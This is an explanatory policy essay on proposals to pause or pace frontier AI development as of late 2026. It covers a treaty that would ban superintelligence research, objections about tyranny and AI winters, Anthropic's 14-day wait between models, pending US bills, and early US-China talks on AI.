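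The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, since better algorithms would otherwise offset the limit on computing. Its drafters say that banning research is normally a bad idea and regret having to propose it. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Possible conditions for lifting the ban include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that its methods work. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first. The drafters admit that the political will does not exist yet, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up.

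Growth would still be surprisingly fast under Plan A, even though it is a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's economic model projects that world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. MacAskill thought 10% a year would be a good pace. So even if advocates of Plan A got everything they wanted, the world would still face many of the paper's grand challenges within a decade, and would have to prepare for them.

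Advocates of a pause are already doing some preparation. Drafting a treaty before anyone is willing to sign it counts as preparedness in the sense used in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion". Alexander says the AI Futures Project released Plan A so that a plausible plan would be ready when a crisis came. Lifland's fallback, in which a country goes as slowly as it safely can, needs even more advance work, because the country must be able to tell how far ahead it is and which systems are dangerous.

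### Would a pause do harm?

Critics made the best-known version of the case against a pause in 2023. They argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, and had mostly produced failed theories before GPT-3 came out in 2020. They also argued that a pause in only some countries would push research towards the least careful developers, and that progress would speed up sharply once the pause ended. A pause that every country had to obey, they said, might require a tyrannical world government. One critic put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if a global pause worked, and the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2%. Advocates replied that they wanted a treaty with inspections, like the one on nuclear weapons, and had never proposed a brief halt followed by no rules.

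The point about research is out of date. A pause in late 2026 would leave researchers with far more capable models than they had in 2023, and both Plan A and Plan S let people keep using them.

The worry about tyranny has held up better. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers they propose, which include tracking researchers. They think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their inspectors would mostly watch large data centres, which is much less intrusive than watching everyone. But if algorithms keep improving, training will eventually be possible on ordinary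 computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Hodak's objection therefore becomes stronger the longer a ban lasts, unless the ban on research works very well.

A newer objection is that a pause would never end. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment drive AI forward. Investment depends on momentum and would be difficult to restart once investors lost confidence, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little funding or interest. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

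Grace had answered the general worry that a pause might never end a few weeks earlier. She compared people with this worry to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argued that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, and there is no reason to think later generations will be worse at deciding when to restart. Her reply is persuasive against the worry about a permanent pause, but less so against the worry about a delay of twenty or thirty years, during which many people alive today would die without the medical advances that AI might have brought.

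Wolajacy's fear is also hard to combine with MacAskill's. MacAskill worries that companies would keep buying chips during a pause, while wolajacy worries that they would stop investing. Either could happen, depending on whether investors expected the pause to end soon, but a critic who raises both worries should say which is more likely. Investors would have less reason to leave under Plan A, because companies could keep training and selling better models up to a limit that rises over time.

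In July 2026 the AI researcher Joshua Achiam complained that advocates of slowing down do not say what the extra time is for. Plan A gives a fairly full answer. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox list three uses for roughly a decade of slower and more open development: solving alignment, spreading AI's benefits, and keeping power out of a few hands.

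Achiam's complaint applies more strongly to plans to wait for several decades. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one supporter of a longer halt wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. The AI Futures Project's side replied that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence within thirty years was almost impossible, and suggested better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors as other uses of the time. Another participant simply hoped that a delay would give someone time to come up with a miracle. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of preparations would give advocates of a long pause more definite proposals for using the time.

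## How likely is a coordinated slowdown as of late 2026?

Some kind of slowdown is more likely than it was in March 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but it would probably be mild. A full pause still looks very unlikely in the next year or two. Coordinated pacing among American companies, probably backed by a law, is now a realistic possibility. A deal that the United States and China could each verify is much further off, although the two governments have begun to talk about AI. As of early December 2026, no binding limit on the speed of AI progress is in force.

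### A full pause

The most prominent calls to slow down in 2026 came from people who build AI, and most of them did not ask for a pause. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by September. They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, but left open when to use those tools.

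The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They don't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The signatures show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but they don't show how many would use it.

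Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though he expects that progress "will still seem fast". In November, however, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

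People who want a halt think this is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He compared Amodei's September plan to slowing to about 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 km/h rather than 50.

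The odds of a pause could change quickly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that political will may grow dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale when they wanted something enough. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. If he is right, today's politics are a poor guide to what governments would do after a disaster.

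### Pacing among American companies

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so companies may keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower race. An agreement or a law could solve this, and several of the people who would have to comply say they want one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

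Their support has required little of them so far. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence, because it shows what a company that favours pacing will do without a law. Amodei's November essay proposes a legal "speed limit", a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said it might lengthen this over time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the gap between the two figures shows the pressure AI companies face from investors. Anthropic had gone public that same month.

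Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But if the strongest supporter of a 60-day wait will wait only 14 days on its own, less enthusiastic companies will probably wait even less.

The White House has so far preferred self-regulation. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters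 the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules for its own benefit.

Companies also face a legal risk if they privately agree to slow down, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit output. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against detailed talks. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely remove this risk.

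Congress is considering such laws but has passed none. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to pacing AI development because it would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

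The November elections improved the prospects for these bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January (Parekh 2026, *AI*). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Supporters of regulation also disagree with business groups and their allies about state laws. None of the three proposals would override stronger state rules. But Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework will help only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes in the conservative *National Review* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

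If Congress does pass a law in 2027, it will more likely require testing and outside evaluators than limit how fast companies develop AI. The largest companies have already accepted evaluators in principle, and a lawmaker can support testing without believing AI is moving too fast. The law could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, since evaluators inside a company could see how it uses its newest models.

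### A verified deal with China

In his September essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI development while continuing to limit sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China's government objected within two days. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said all parties should work together on AI and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A state-run newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

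Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei wants both because a larger American lead would leave more room to slow down. But China has little reason to accept a deal that keeps it behind unless it gets something valuable in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to share power and benefits with rivals is meant to solve this problem, but neither government has offered anything like it.

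The two governments did start talking, however. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither commitment limits what either country may build. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and contrasts Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control, with Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

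The Cold War offers a mixed precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in August signed a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. But formal talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and the treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. They did not limit the number of long-range missiles each held until 1972.

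Carlsmith argues that governments have some leverage over computing power, because advanced AI needs a great many chips from a very specific supply chain. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, as underground nuclear tests were. Suppose a country hides chips equal to 1% of today's total and secretly makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After a little over four years, the hidden chips could do as much as all of today's chips can do with today's algorithms. Verification might therefore work for a few years and then steadily get worse.

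Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers take the next step once they have shown that it is safe. Green-lighting is harder to organise, because an international body that approves new models may need to see the algorithms behind them, and countries will be reluctant to share those with a rival. This is a problem for supporters of pacing, who want progress to continue under supervision. Governments are easier to persuade to accept pacing than a pause, but pacing may be harder for them to verify. To check a 60-day wait, an inspector would have to know what each company's newest model was working on, which is far harder than checking that a data centre is switched off.

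### What a slowdown could cost

Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would slow AI down considerably as it approached very powerful systems. He criticises people who accept that AI could destroy humanity but reject restraint in every case. On that view, he writes, if survival turns out to require slowing down, "our plan is to die". His doubts are about how restraint would work in practice.

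He worries most about concentrated power, because an international system for approving AI development may put that development in very few hands. He also worries that careful countries would lose ground to authoritarian ones. Both risks are small if American companies wait a few months, but could be very large in a halt of many years.

A badly designed rule could also cause a backlash against restraint without making anyone safer. Governments might then find it harder to pass a better rule when they needed one. This is a problem for Grace's view that bad rules mostly just slow things down by accident. Carlsmith also shares MacAskill's concern that progress could surge once restraint ends.

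### What could people do with the extra time?

A 90-day wait delays AI progress by less than 90 days, because the company keeps doing research with its older model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In 90 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 60 days with the new one, so it loses only 30 days. If the new model would make research three times as fast, the company loses 60 days. The rule delays progress most when progress is about to speed up most, which is desirable in a rule meant to limit its speed. With a 14-day wait and a 1.5-times speed-up, the company loses less than five days.

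Waits add up if they apply to every new frontier model. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter for the reason above. So even the longer waits would add at most about as much time as most of the SAFE AI Act's measures need to take effect.

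Short delays still help with work a company can do by itself. Amodei says delaying Anthropic's next model helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. These figures come from Anthropic and don't show how serious the issues were, but they suggest a few weeks can make a practical difference.

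Several of the preparations in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" could also fit into 90 days. Developers could test a new model more thoroughly and decide how it should respond to an order that may be unconstitutional. Governments could start training officials and give them access to the strongest models. Governments could also agree on what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion, if officials have already worked out how to measure it.

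Public institutions would struggle with anything shorter. The US Food and Drug Administration gives 15 days' notice for a public meeting, a day longer than Anthropic's wait. MacAskill's proposed convention would give countries a month to negotiate, which seems feasible only if diplomats arrive with drafts that governments have already discussed at length.

New institutions take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it began in July 1957. The treaty that assigned it to check that countries without nuclear weapons were not building them took effect only in 1970. AI advisers might speed up the drafting, but governments would still have to trust one another, win approval at home, and hire and train inspectors.

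A delay of several years could leave time for all of this. It could also give voters a chance to replace leaders who handled AI badly, and give alignment researchers time to test whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next. But a delay that long would almost certainly need China's cooperation, and an agreement would need to be ready before the delay could begin.
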